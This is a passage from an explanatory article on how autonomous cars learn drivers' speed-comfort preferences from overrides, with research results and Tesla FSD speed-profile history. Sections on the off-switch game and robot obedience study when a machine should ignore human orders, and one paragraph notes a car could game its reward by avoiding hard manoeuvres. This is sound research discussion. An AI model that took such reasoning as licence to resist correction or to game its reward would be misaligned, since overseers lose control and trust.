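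None of the car's features measured acceleration or jerk, so the experiments do not show that QuickLAP can learn how gently someone wants to brake. Recording, transcribing and interpreting an utterance took roughly three to six seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels 44 to 94 m. An explanation given at a yellow light would therefore mostly help at the next yellow light. QuickLAP can use a remark such as "there's a van right behind me" only if the designer has already given the car a feature for traffic behind it.

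Drivers can also state a preference before anything goes wrong. *Drive My Way* (2026) converts a style instruction and the driving situation into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, which experts review before training. An instruction avoids the need to interpret a pedal press, but drivers must know what they want before they have felt it.

### Learning only the difference

A car that already drives well may need only a small correction to its reward. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, therefore write the driver's reward as the car's existing reward plus an unknown remainder, and learn only the remainder:

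driver's reward = car's reward + weights × features on which they differ

The method doesn't need the formula for the car's reward. It assumes that the existing policy follows the noisy-choice model, in which actions with better long-term results are exponentially more likely. The policy's probabilities then give a rating for each action, and training can add the remainder to those ratings.

In the researchers' motorway simulation, the car's reward gave up to 0.4 points for speed and subtracted 0.5 for a collision. The car changed lanes freely to make progress. A person watched and took over with the keyboard to keep it in the right-hand lane where possible. This preference adds one term to the reward. Training continued until the person was in control less than 5% of the time.

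| Method | Steps of human control needed |
|---|---|
| Learn only the difference | 654 |
| Learn the whole reward, starting from the existing policy | 1,270 |
| Learn the whole reward, starting from a random policy | 2,482 |

These figures are averages of three trials per method, and the person was following an instruction rather than expressing a personal preference. A dislike of firm braking might take longer to learn, because it depends more on the situation than a lane preference does.

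MEReQ also learns from the absence of overrides. It labels most of each uninterrupted stretch as good enough, but leaves out the last part before a takeover, when the driver was presumably becoming unhappy. In the simulated motorway task with an artificial driver, this made learning steadier without noticeably reducing the number of corrections needed. If overriding takes effort, the label is too generous, because 40 slightly harsh stops that a driver put up with would all count as good enough. Judging success by how rarely the driver intervenes has the same weakness, because a driver who has given up correcting the car also rarely intervenes.

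A designer could restrict the remainder to features such as speed and acceleration, so that overrides cannot reduce the penalty for a collision. Jeon and colleagues suggest that designers of autonomous cars may need to impose constraints like this before learning begins. Otherwise, a driver who often accelerates through late yellow lights might teach the car to run red ones.

### When should a machine defer?

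So far the driver has intervened without being asked, but a car could also announce its next action and let the driver refuse. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse when a machine whose goal is the best result for a person should do this. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It is uncertain whether the action would help or harm the person.

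Suppose a car could overtake a slow lorry. Overtaking is worth 2 points to a time-first driver and −1 to a comfort-first driver, and staying behind is worth 0. The table shows the driver's expected result, depending on how sure the car is of the driver's type. A noisy driver accepts or refuses with the same probabilities as at the yellow light.

| Probability of a time-first driver | Overtake without asking | Ask a driver who never errs | Ask a noisy driver |
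|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 77% | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.56 |

If the driver never errs, asking is always at least as good as acting, because the driver refuses only when refusing is better. If the driver sometimes errs, asking is better only until the car is about 75% sure. One press of the accelerator at a yellow light raised the probability to 77%, which would be just enough to make this car stop asking. That seems too little evidence, and it shows how heavily the car's decision to ask depends on having the right model of the driver.

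Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of deferring = σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess)

A car has more reason to defer to a person when it is unsure what they want, and less when they are likely to make mistakes. The researchers give an extreme example where the car should not defer, in which it is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

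Designers cannot solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it then could not identify useful actions to propose. The loss grows with the number of available actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief and any pattern of human error, and argues that normal distributions and the noisy-choice model are typically unrealistic.

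The game also leaves out the time and effort a driver needs to answer the car's questions. At a yellow light, a driver could not answer in time, and a driver who had to approve every lane change might gain little from the automation. In most supervised cars, the pedals take effect without approval from the software anyway. The designer can still decide how soon the car returns to its own plan after an override, and how much the override changes that plan next time.

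### When the missing feature is the one that matters

A car is sometimes right to ignore an override. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) say that a car going too fast in snow should give way when its owner tries to take over, but that it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate.

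If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best estimating robot does better on average than the obedient one. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn.

The result can reverse when the model lacks a feature. Suppose a car's reward counts only time and discomfort, and the driver brakes on a snowy road because they are worried about grip. Braking makes the trip slower and less comfortable, so no sensible weights on those two features would favour it. The car would treat the override as a mistake and speed up again. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed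 more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure whether grip matters should include it, even though the car then has more weights to learn.

A robot can also test whether it is missing features. If it uses the weights that best explain a person's first order, it should nearly always choose the action the person ordered. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey ten orders and check how often the weights fitted to a single order would have led it to the same action. If it often disagrees, its features probably cannot explain what the person wants, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

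*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) applies a similar idea to individual corrections. If a person's push is a poor way to achieve any of the objectives in the robot's model, the robot learns little from it. A car built this way would not infer from the braking in snow that its driver prefers slow, uncomfortable trips.

Both checks detect overrides that the known features cannot explain. They would not flag the driver with a van close behind, because a preference for saving time explains that press. To conclude otherwise, the car would need a sensor record of the van and a feature that uses it.

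## What have records of real overrides shown?

Researchers have used records of drivers' overrides to train software that crashes less often in simulation. The records contain much less evidence about comfort. Few overrides in the largest set described here concerned braking. Some researchers also discard any override that has no visible cause in the surrounding traffic.

### Distance without an override

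In an early experiment, overrides determined almost the whole reward. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a small electric Renault to follow a lane on 250 m of private road, using a single camera. At each step the car earned a reward equal to its forward speed, and the drive ended when the safety driver took control. The total reward for a drive, before discounting, was therefore the distance the car covered without an override.

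The best policy completed the route without an override after 11 practice drives, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 m in total. A policy that only drove straight needed 11 overrides. Speeds were low because a drive also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

This reward has no comfort term, but the driver could have penalized discomfort by taking over. If the driver had taken over after every harsh stop, the car would have lost the rest of that drive's reward and learned to brake gently. In the experiment, the driver took over when the car left its lane and could not recover, so the car lost no reward for a rough ride within the lane.

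Some overrides had nothing to do with the car's driving, for instance when another motorist wanted to use the road. The driver could then undo the drive, which restored the policy to its earlier state. Nobody has to guess later why the driver stepped in, but the driver must understand the training and label each override on the spot.

Kendall and colleagues expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved, because overrides would become rarer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, quote an average of 47,000 km per disengagement for automated vehicles in the United States. At 50 km/h, that is 940 hours of driving, or about 34 million 0.1-second steps, for each override. Kendall's team also saw a possible loophole in which a car could prolong its drives by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic.

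### Miles per disengagement

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report their test mileage and disengagements every year. Without improving its software, a company can raise its miles per disengagement by testing on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

California's latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. They leave out driving under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service, and systems below Level 3 on the industry's automation scale, the lowest level at which a driver may stop watching the road. The reports therefore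 exclude supervised cars, whose owners can override the system whenever they dislike how it drives.

California is now replacing the measure. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old rule counted every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The department adopted new rules in April 2026 and is phasing some of them in (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*, 2026). Companies will instead report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking. A test driver's takeover will count as a system failure only if a malfunction or degradation prevented the software from driving reliably.

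This is probably better for monitoring safety, but it removes a possible source of evidence about comfort. If a test driver takes over because the car brakes too sharply at yellow lights, the new figures will not include the event unless the braking is extreme. Under the definition the California DMV proposed in February, a braking event counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A car could therefore stop from 35 mph at 4.9 m/s² without a report, even though passengers seem to start objecting at much lower decelerations.

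### 11,162 takeovers in three Chinese cities

Manufacturers can collect far more detail from cars they have already sold. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, where drivers or safety testers supervised the vehicles. Each vehicle saved the 30 seconds before and after a takeover, including the sensor data, the software's plans and the driver's response. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments.

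The simplest way to use these recordings is to train the software to copy them, but this can teach it the wrong behavior. If a driver brakes at the last moment for a pedestrian, the recording from a few seconds earlier shows the car continuing and then braking hard, so software that copies it learns to brake late and hard. Drivers also sometimes take over when the software had a good plan, and copying them teaches it to abandon that plan.

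Ren and colleagues correct the recordings before training on them:

1. They shift the driver's correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, which gives five alternative paths. They replace any that would start at a very different speed or heading from the car's own.
2. They add the software's 32 original plans and three randomly altered versions of each, in case the driver had no need to step in or an earlier correction would leave the road.
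3. They train a second neural network to score all these paths. It learns mainly from normal driving and from what drivers do after taking over. For the six seconds before a takeover, it also learns to score the recorded path below the alternatives.
4. Within those six seconds, they replace the recorded path with the highest-scoring alternative, but only if the alternative wins by a set margin.

The method replaced about 34% of the training targets in the six seconds before takeovers. Without the six-second window and the margin, it replaced 78% of them and the success rate fell by two percentage points, which suggests that much of the recorded driving was worth keeping.

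The researchers tested the software in 587 scenes they had rebuilt from other takeover recordings. The simulated car moved freely, but the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths. A drive succeeded if the software produced valid paths and the car did not hit another road user, an obstacle or a kerb.

| Type of scene | Number of scenes | Original software | Copying drivers | Corrected recordings |
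|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Copying drivers led to 26 more successes than the original software, and training on corrected recordings led to 63 more. Copying did slightly worse in two types of scene, which fits the researchers' concern about misleading corrections, but the differences were only five cut-ins and one obstacle, so they could be due to chance.

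None of these figures measures comfort. In one of the researchers' examples, the original software braked at no more than about 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The retrained software started braking earlier, reached about 3.8 m/s² and avoided the collision. The harder braking was clearly right, but a comfort term based on peak deceleration would give a better score to the drive that ended in the collision.

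Shifting a correction earlier does not make it gentler, because the shifted path keeps the driver's original motion. Suppose a driver stops from 35 mph at 3 m/s², which takes 41 m. Starting one second earlier would leave 56 m, enough to stop at 2.2 m/s². A car following the shifted path would still brake at 3 m/s² and stop about 16 m too soon. One of the randomly altered plans might contain a gentler stop, but the scoring does not reward gentleness directly.

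### Why so few takeovers concern braking

Before the researchers removed faulty recordings, navigation accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. Braking, traffic signals and everything else made up the remaining 8.4%, so braking was the main reason for at most about one takeover in 12.

These categories describe the driving problem, not what the driver felt, so we can't conclude from them that drivers were happy with the braking. A takeover during a lane change could be a response to harsh steering or to a gap that was safe but too small for comfort. Drivers also have more reason to override a wrong turn they can still prevent than to take over after a jolt.

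The recordings also begin with a takeover, so if a driver presses the accelerator because the car is too slow at a yellow light, and the system stays on, the press would probably not be recorded. These overrides could be the most useful for setting the balance between time and comfort, because the driver is content to let the car keep driving but wants it to drive differently.

The recordings also omit the ordinary stops that drivers accepted, so they cannot show how often each kind of stop provokes a takeover. Suppose a fleet makes 5,000 hard stops and 95,000 gentle ones, and drivers take over in 100 of the hard stops and 300 of the gentle ones. A hard stop is then about six times as likely to provoke a takeover (2% against 0.3%), even though the recordings contain three times as many takeovers during gentle stops. To find comfort faults by comparing these rates, a manufacturer would have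 to keep at least a brief record of every stop, including how hard the car braked and whether the driver touched a pedal.

Even then, it would help to ask drivers for their reasons, as the earlier study of 17 commuters did. A short note could show whether a driver objected to the braking or the route, although a driver who was only slightly annoyed might not bother to write one.

### Discarding takeovers without a visible cause

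Zhou and colleagues studied robotaxi takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou and tried to identify the reason for each one automatically, so that they could retrain the driving policy only when it had failed. Their program looks at the period before the takeover and uses the policy's past experience to predict where each nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian could be one second later. If any of them moved to a position with a predicted probability below 0.01%, the program marks that moment as the start of the cause. If they all moved as expected, it labels the takeover "casual" and discards it.

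When the program finds a cause, the researchers build a simulation around it and vary what happens next. They tested this on 100 reconstructed cases in which a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road and 100 in which a car overtook and cut in sharply. A policy trained on only a few cases of each kind collided in none of the crossing cases and 6% of the cut-in cases. A policy trained by just replaying the recordings collided in 45% and 42%, respectively.

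The test of the discarding step was less realistic. The researchers took 2,400 moments from normal driving and treated each as a casual takeover. The program discarded 92.5% of them, or 99.7% when it ignored everything more than 20 m away. This shows that the program rarely finds a cause in uneventful traffic, but drivers who take over in such traffic may still have a good reason.

Overrides made as a matter of taste would mostly be among the discarded cases, because the program looks for surprising behaviour by other road users and does not examine how harshly the car itself was driving. If the car brakes too hard for a yellow light at a quiet junction, or passes too close to a cyclist who is riding steadily in a straight line, nobody nearby has done anything unusual. Keeping these cases would not have helped this study much anyway, because the reward used for retraining covers speed, progress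 and collisions but not comfort.

A designer interested in comfort could search the discarded cases for patterns. If many drivers take over at the same bend in normal traffic, the car is probably handling the bend badly, because drivers who take over on a whim are less likely to do so at the same place.

Buses would suit this approach because they repeat the same route. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *DTCCL* that takeovers of autonomous buses are often concentrated at particular places, such as unprotected left turns and busy merges. They also wanted to remove casual takeovers, so they replayed the recorded situations in simulation with the original planning software and kept 756 in which it consistently failed. They do not specify whether an uncomfortable ride counted as a failure.

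The researchers then created variations of these situations, making small changes from which the bus could still recover safely, or making the situation unsafe, for example by adding a slow vehicle ahead. They trained the software to copy the drivers' corrections and to distinguish recoverable situations from unsafe ones. The table shows its scores in simulations of more than 2,500 real takeovers. Higher scores are better.

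| Training | Overall | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 44.56 | 41.08 | 42.87 | 61.28 |
| Copying drivers | 51.53 | 44.50 | 60.04 | 60.88 |
| Full method | 69.66 | 75.42 | 85.67 | 58.70 |

(The paper reports an overall improvement of 48.6%, but these scores imply 56% over the original software and 35% over copying drivers.)

Progress nearly doubled while comfort fell by 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower comfort to more conservative and proactive driving. Comfort may instead have fallen because the bus moved more, since a stationary bus has no acceleration or jerk. A small loss of comfort may be acceptable for that much progress, but the safety driver is not the best person to judge, because the driver sits and can see the road ahead, while some passengers may be standing and facing backward.

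### When a program plays the driver

Researchers outside companies have little access to real takeover data, so some let a program supervise a simulated car. The program's rules determine which faults it corrects. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used a program with complete data on the simulated traffic to supervise a camera-based driving policy. The program took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering command differed too much from the policy's, but never because of harsh braking.

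The policy first learned to copy the program's corrections and then to choose them over its own actions. After four rounds, the share of test routes it completed on time without violations rose from 25% to 41%. Its comfort score barely changed, rising from 20.4 to 22.9. VAD, the older system on which the policy's design is based, scored 46.0 for comfort but succeeded on only 15% of routes.

Liu and colleagues argue that comfort comparisons are meaningful only between systems that drive about equally well. This is reasonable, because a car that fails to brake for a hazard may ride smoothly before crashing. But their policy already scored low on comfort before it learned from any takeovers, so learning to handle emergencies cannot explain the low score.

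A rule for restarting the car may have contributed. If the car stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front, the rule applied 70% throttle for one second. This cut the share of routes that ran out of time from 29% to 14%, but the score for avoiding traffic violations also fell. The paper does not report how the rule affected comfort, though 70% throttle from a standstill would probably feel abrupt.

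Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, ran separate simulated experiments with people and with a supervising program. The screen showed the car's predicted path over the next second, and people used a gamepad to take over if they expected the car to fail. The method assumes that each correction would also be preferable at the next few points on that path, so the policy learns more from each override.

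With human supervisors, the policy succeeded in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, and people had controlled the car for 29% of those steps. The best competing method succeeded in 46% of test drives and needed human control for 49% of steps. Applying each correction to the next 0.4 seconds of the predicted path worked best. Applying it further ahead gave worse results because the correction was no longer right by then.

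Showing drivers the planned path could also help them override uncomfortable driving, since they could see hard braking coming and intervene before they felt it. The experiment did not test this, and people watching a screen cannot feel a car brake. The main results measure success and distance covered rather than acceleration or jerk, although in an example on one map the steering is smoother than a competing method's.

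The supervising program had a more obvious bias. It took over if the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow on average. It had no rule against harsh acceleration or braking, so a policy trained this way gets no corrections for rough driving. Good results with this simulated driver therefore do not show that the method can learn what passengers find comfortable.

### Cars that passengers cannot override

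Robotaxi passengers do not leave a record of overrides, so companies must rely on other evidence, such as ratings, complaints and repeat rides. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. Official data will not fill this gap in California, because the hard-braking reports that the DMV proposed in February would cover test driving but not commercial deployment.

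A rating usually covers the whole ride. A passenger who gives three stars after a trip with 30 stops may have disliked one of them, or may have been annoyed by a long wait for the car. Passengers could mark the moment something feels wrong by pressing a button, as Motional's staff do with their tablets. But a passenger who is reading or talking may not want to keep assessing the driving.

Complaints are often more specific than overrides, but they also miss small annoyances, because only people who feel strongly enough write them. Drivers who can override the car sometimes complain too, as some have about Tesla's speed settings.

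Repeat rides require no extra effort from passengers, but they also depend on prices, waiting times and the alternatives. A company could separate the effect of the driving from these influences by randomly assigning passengers to a brisk or a gentle setting for several weeks. Reward conditioning would allow a single policy to provide both settings. If about half of passengers normally returned, the company would need roughly 10,000 people on each setting for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in the return rate at the 5% significance level.

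A large operator could run such a trial to compare the time saved with the comfort lost under real conditions, though the results would not show which stop a passenger disliked. Separate results for airport trips, commutes and journeys home at night could show whether one setting suits them all.

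## Who should set the balance between speed and comfort?

Such a trial might not tell a company which balance to use for the next passenger. The designer could choose one balance for everybody. The person in the car could choose instead, as in the prototype with fast and comfortable modes, and reward conditioning lets a single policy offer many more than two settings. Or a model could infer what each person wants from how they drive and when they intervene. Tesla has moved away from letting people choose and is working towards inferring what they want, and some of its owners object.

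### One setting for everybody

A single setting works fairly well if passengers' tastes differ only moderately. On the simple 150 m trip, suppose one passenger's ideal drive has a peak acceleration of 2 m/s² and takes 21.2 seconds, while another's peaks at 1 m/s² and takes 30 seconds. If the designer sets the peak at 1.4 m/s² for both, the trip takes 25.2 seconds. Under each passenger's own weights, the total penalty is higher than in their ideal drive by 4% for the first passenger and 5% for the second.

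The compromise gets worse as passengers' preferences diverge. If the second passenger's ideal peak were 0.5 m/s², a middle setting of 1 m/s² would add 15% to the first passenger's penalty and 24% to the second's. The designer also cannot know whether today's passenger has a train to catch or feels sick.

### How Tesla removed the maximum speed

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in October 2026, after Germany objected that the old name was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*).

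Tesla drivers used to have two controls, according to an older manual page, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. One selected a driving style (Chill, Standard or Hurry), and the other set the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit. In October 2024 Phil Duan, a principal software engineer at Tesla, called set speed "a legacy concept from cruise control". He thought the driver should specify only a destination and a style, according to Magid's *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*.

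Version 14 arrived in October 2025 (Electrek, 2025). It removed the maximum-speed setting and left drivers with speed profiles, which eventually numbered five and control lane changes as well as speed. Duan wrote that Tesla had deleted the maximum-speed setting because it was still too complicated.

The table lists the definitions from Tesla's current manual page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, next to speeds that three writers reported from their own cars. The writers are Magid, Fred Lambert of Electrek (*Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*), and a Teslarati writer (*Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*).

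| Profile | Tesla's definition | What individual owners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Within the limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes | A couple of mph over |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to traffic | 70 mph in a 65 zone, 30 mph in a 20 mph school zone, 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 zone |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes | 32 mph in a 35 zone while the traffic ahead pulled away |

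These are anecdotes from a few drivers using different software versions. They show that such speeds happen, but not how often.

Lambert got a speeding ticket at 78 km/h, less than two minutes after switching the system on to show it to friends. Under the old setting, Lambert would have capped the car at 15 km/h over the limit, or about 65 km/h. Drivers remain responsible for any fine. When police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, the driver blamed Autopilot. The police replied that driver assistance "does not replace the driver", according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*.

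On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, ruled out bringing back maximum-speed control. He was replying to a tester who hoped the setting would never return, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. He called it "an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good, and said Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". Several owners objected. One in Australia replied that they disengaged the system mainly because of incorrect speed zones.

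### Should drivers get the setting back?

Elluswamy and Duan have a reasonable case. A percentage over the speed limit that suits one road may not suit another, since 20% over means 36 mph in a 30 mph zone and 78 mph in a 65 mph zone. The right speed also depends on the surrounding traffic, and even Lambert does not want a car that drives at exactly 50 km/h while everyone else does 60.

Tesla makes the same argument to European regulators in its *Article 39*, which presents its evidence for approval. Tesla randomly sampled 708 European cases in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it. This supports the claim that the car follows traffic, but it doesn't show that the speed was safe or that the driver wanted it. The argument also doesn't apply on an empty street outside a school, where there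 is no traffic to follow.

The profiles also force drivers to accept speed and lane-changing behaviour as a package. Someone who likes to drive briskly but stay in one lane has no matching profile, because the faster profiles change lanes more often. Separate controls with five levels each would offer 25 combinations instead of five. Updates can also change how a profile behaves, whereas a ceiling of 65 km/h keeps the same meaning. The writer for Teslarati complained that profiles behaved differently after updates. *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*, by the same writer, argues that the gaps between neighbouring profiles had become too large.

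Learning the driver's implied preferences could eventually make the profiles unnecessary, but the owners' stories show how easily it could go wrong. Lambert let the car reach 78 km/h, and Magid let it pass a school at 30 mph as an experiment, after checking that no children were there. A model that treated the absence of an override as approval would classify both drivers as content. Overrides on side streets could also fall because Lambert, unhappy with the system, now drives those streets manually.

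A profile change is easier to interpret than a pedal press because the driver has explicitly asked for a different style. Teslarati's writer changes profiles constantly. But each profile combines speed with lane changes, so a driver who switches from Hurry to Standard may have disliked either the speed or the lane changes.

Tesla could let the model learn a driver's preferred speed and choose any speed below a maximum that the driver sets. As long as the driver pays the fines, this seems better than removing the maximum.

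### When the car has the wrong limit

A ceiling tied to the speed limit works only if the car can identify the limit. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian road-safety group, drove a Model 3 for about 400 km over three days with FSD in its Standard profile. The Belgian version still had a speed offset, which the testers set to zero. They also switched off a setting that adjusts the maximum speed to the surroundings.

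A Tesla using FSD broke the speed limit on 16 of 29 tested 30 km/h stretches in Brussels, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally*. Its top speed on those stretches averaged 44 km/h. On roughly 90% of the tested stretches, the car displayed a limit that was too high. Sometimes the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign, then went back to 50.

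The system's main fault was therefore probably in recognizing the speed limit, not in weighing speed against other things. A fixed ceiling of 30 km/h would have helped, but the old percentage setting would not, because 0% above a mistaken limit of 50 km/h is still 50 km/h. The test covered one car, one software version and selected roads, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The group also found that the car generally gave way to pedestrians and cyclists.

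### What Tesla has released since August

Under the release notes from 17 August, archived by the app company Tessie as *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), the five profiles remained and the driver was responsible for speed "at all times". On 20 October the change reached Teslas with older computers, where the scroll wheel on the steering wheel now also selects a profile instead of an exact speed offset, according to Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*. The notes for that update also list fewer false slowdowns and smoother steering as improvements.

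Version 15 followed in November, at first for newer Model Ys in the United States and Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*). It learns route preferences for the start and end of each trip from other Tesla drivers, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. What Tesla drivers generally do may not be what a particular owner wants. It is unclear whether version 15 also infers how fast each driver likes to go.

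Tesla also promised more natural speeds in school zones and bad weather, according to 纯电星球News' *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍* (2026). The car can now also slow down for speed cameras. That should save owners some fines, but it does little for people crossing the road between cameras unless the car slows down there too.

### Working backwards from a driver's choices

Researchers were inferring preferences from ordinary driving long before Tesla announced its plan. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded driving and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Many reward functions fit the same recording. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every way of driving equally good, so it fits anything the driver did.

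Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning deals with this by matching the driver's average behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. That leads to the noisy-choice model used for overrides, with β set to 1 and whole paths as the options.

Suppose a driver makes the same short trip many times and has three ways of doing it.

| Style | Time | Discomfort | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
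| Brisk | 20 s | 6 units | 20% |
| Moderate | 22 s | 3 units | 50% |
| Gentle | 26 s | 1 unit | 30% |

The driver's average trip takes 22.8 seconds and causes 3 units of discomfort. With both weights at zero, the model assigns the three styles equal probability and predicts averages of 22.7 seconds and 3.3 units. The predicted trips are slightly too rough and too quick, so training raises the penalty for discomfort and initially gives a small reward for longer trips. It adjusts both weights until the averages match, which happens at penalties of 0.42 points per second and 0.59 points per unit of discomfort. This driver would therefore accept about 1.4 extra seconds to avoid one unit of discomfort.

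In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) applied this method to individual drivers on a 640 m section of US Highway 101. They split each driver's roughly one-minute recording into 50 five-second stretches, fitted the weights to 35 and tested the result on the other 15. For each stretch, a program generated about 30 candidate paths with different final speeds and lanes.

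The reward included speed, forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk, the gaps in front and behind, and how much the driver's actions would make other vehicles brake. Weights fitted to each driver predicted the test stretches better than one set shared by all drivers. Including the braking of other vehicles also improved the predictions, which suggests that drivers take some account of inconveniencing others.

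The jerk weights are less trustworthy. The recordings were noisy, while the candidate paths were smooth mathematical curves, so the jerk in the two hardly matched. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced each recorded path with a smooth curve before fitting the weights, which left out the small, sharp changes in acceleration that a passenger might have noticed. The recordings also came from morning traffic, where a driver's speed may depend more on the car in front than on personal taste.

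### Half an hour of human driving

Human driving can also shape a policy without anyone working out the reward weights. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a reward with no comfort term. A car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training on this reward alone produced cars that rushed and squeezed through narrow gaps.

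The researchers first trained a small network to copy recorded driving. They then trained a second policy by self-play, using this network as an anchor:

training score = usual reinforcement-learning score − λ × difference from the copied driving

The difference is large when the copying network gives an action a high probability and the new policy gives it a low one. λ sets the weight of this difference. Training compares the policy with the copying network in the situations that the policy's own driving leads to, including ones that the recordings never covered.

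The table shows results from 10,000 recorded scenes of about nine seconds each, in which the policy drove one car and everyone else followed their recorded paths.

| Recorded driving used | Collisions the car caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of recorded human driving cut these collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. However, cars left the road more than twice as often.

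The policy also stopped rushing. Cars finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average without human data and 6.4 seconds with it. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the rushing to discounting, and point out that people usually just want to arrive on time. In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars keep longer gaps, give way at junctions and avoid cutting in.

Many passengers would probably welcome these changes, which came without a comfort term. The balance between speed and comfort now depends on λ and on whose driving the first network copied. Cornelisse and colleagues used the path of the car that recorded each scene, and that car may have been driven more carefully than the others around it. All the tests were in simulation, so they do not show how the ride would feel.

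### Why a driver's balance may not suit a passenger

Both methods reproduce how somebody drives, but as passengers, people tend to prefer a more defensive style than their own, perhaps because they get less warning of what the car will do next.

The three-style example shows that a model could reproduce the driver's habits perfectly and still choose the wrong trip for the passenger. The fitted weights rank the moderate trip first. But for a passenger who values time as the driver does and minds each unit of discomfort twice as much, the gentle trip scores highest, at −12.1 points against −12.8 for the moderate one.

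Inverse reinforcement learning also treats consistent bad habits as preferences. If a driver always brakes late because of inattention, the method will infer that the driver doesn't mind braking hard. To learn what passengers want, a designer would have to collect passengers' choices between rides, or at least record drivers whose passengers are happy with their driving.

### Asking about imaginary trips

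A designer could also ask people directly how they would trade speed against comfort. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for this called EARS, which produces a reward function without test drives or simulations.

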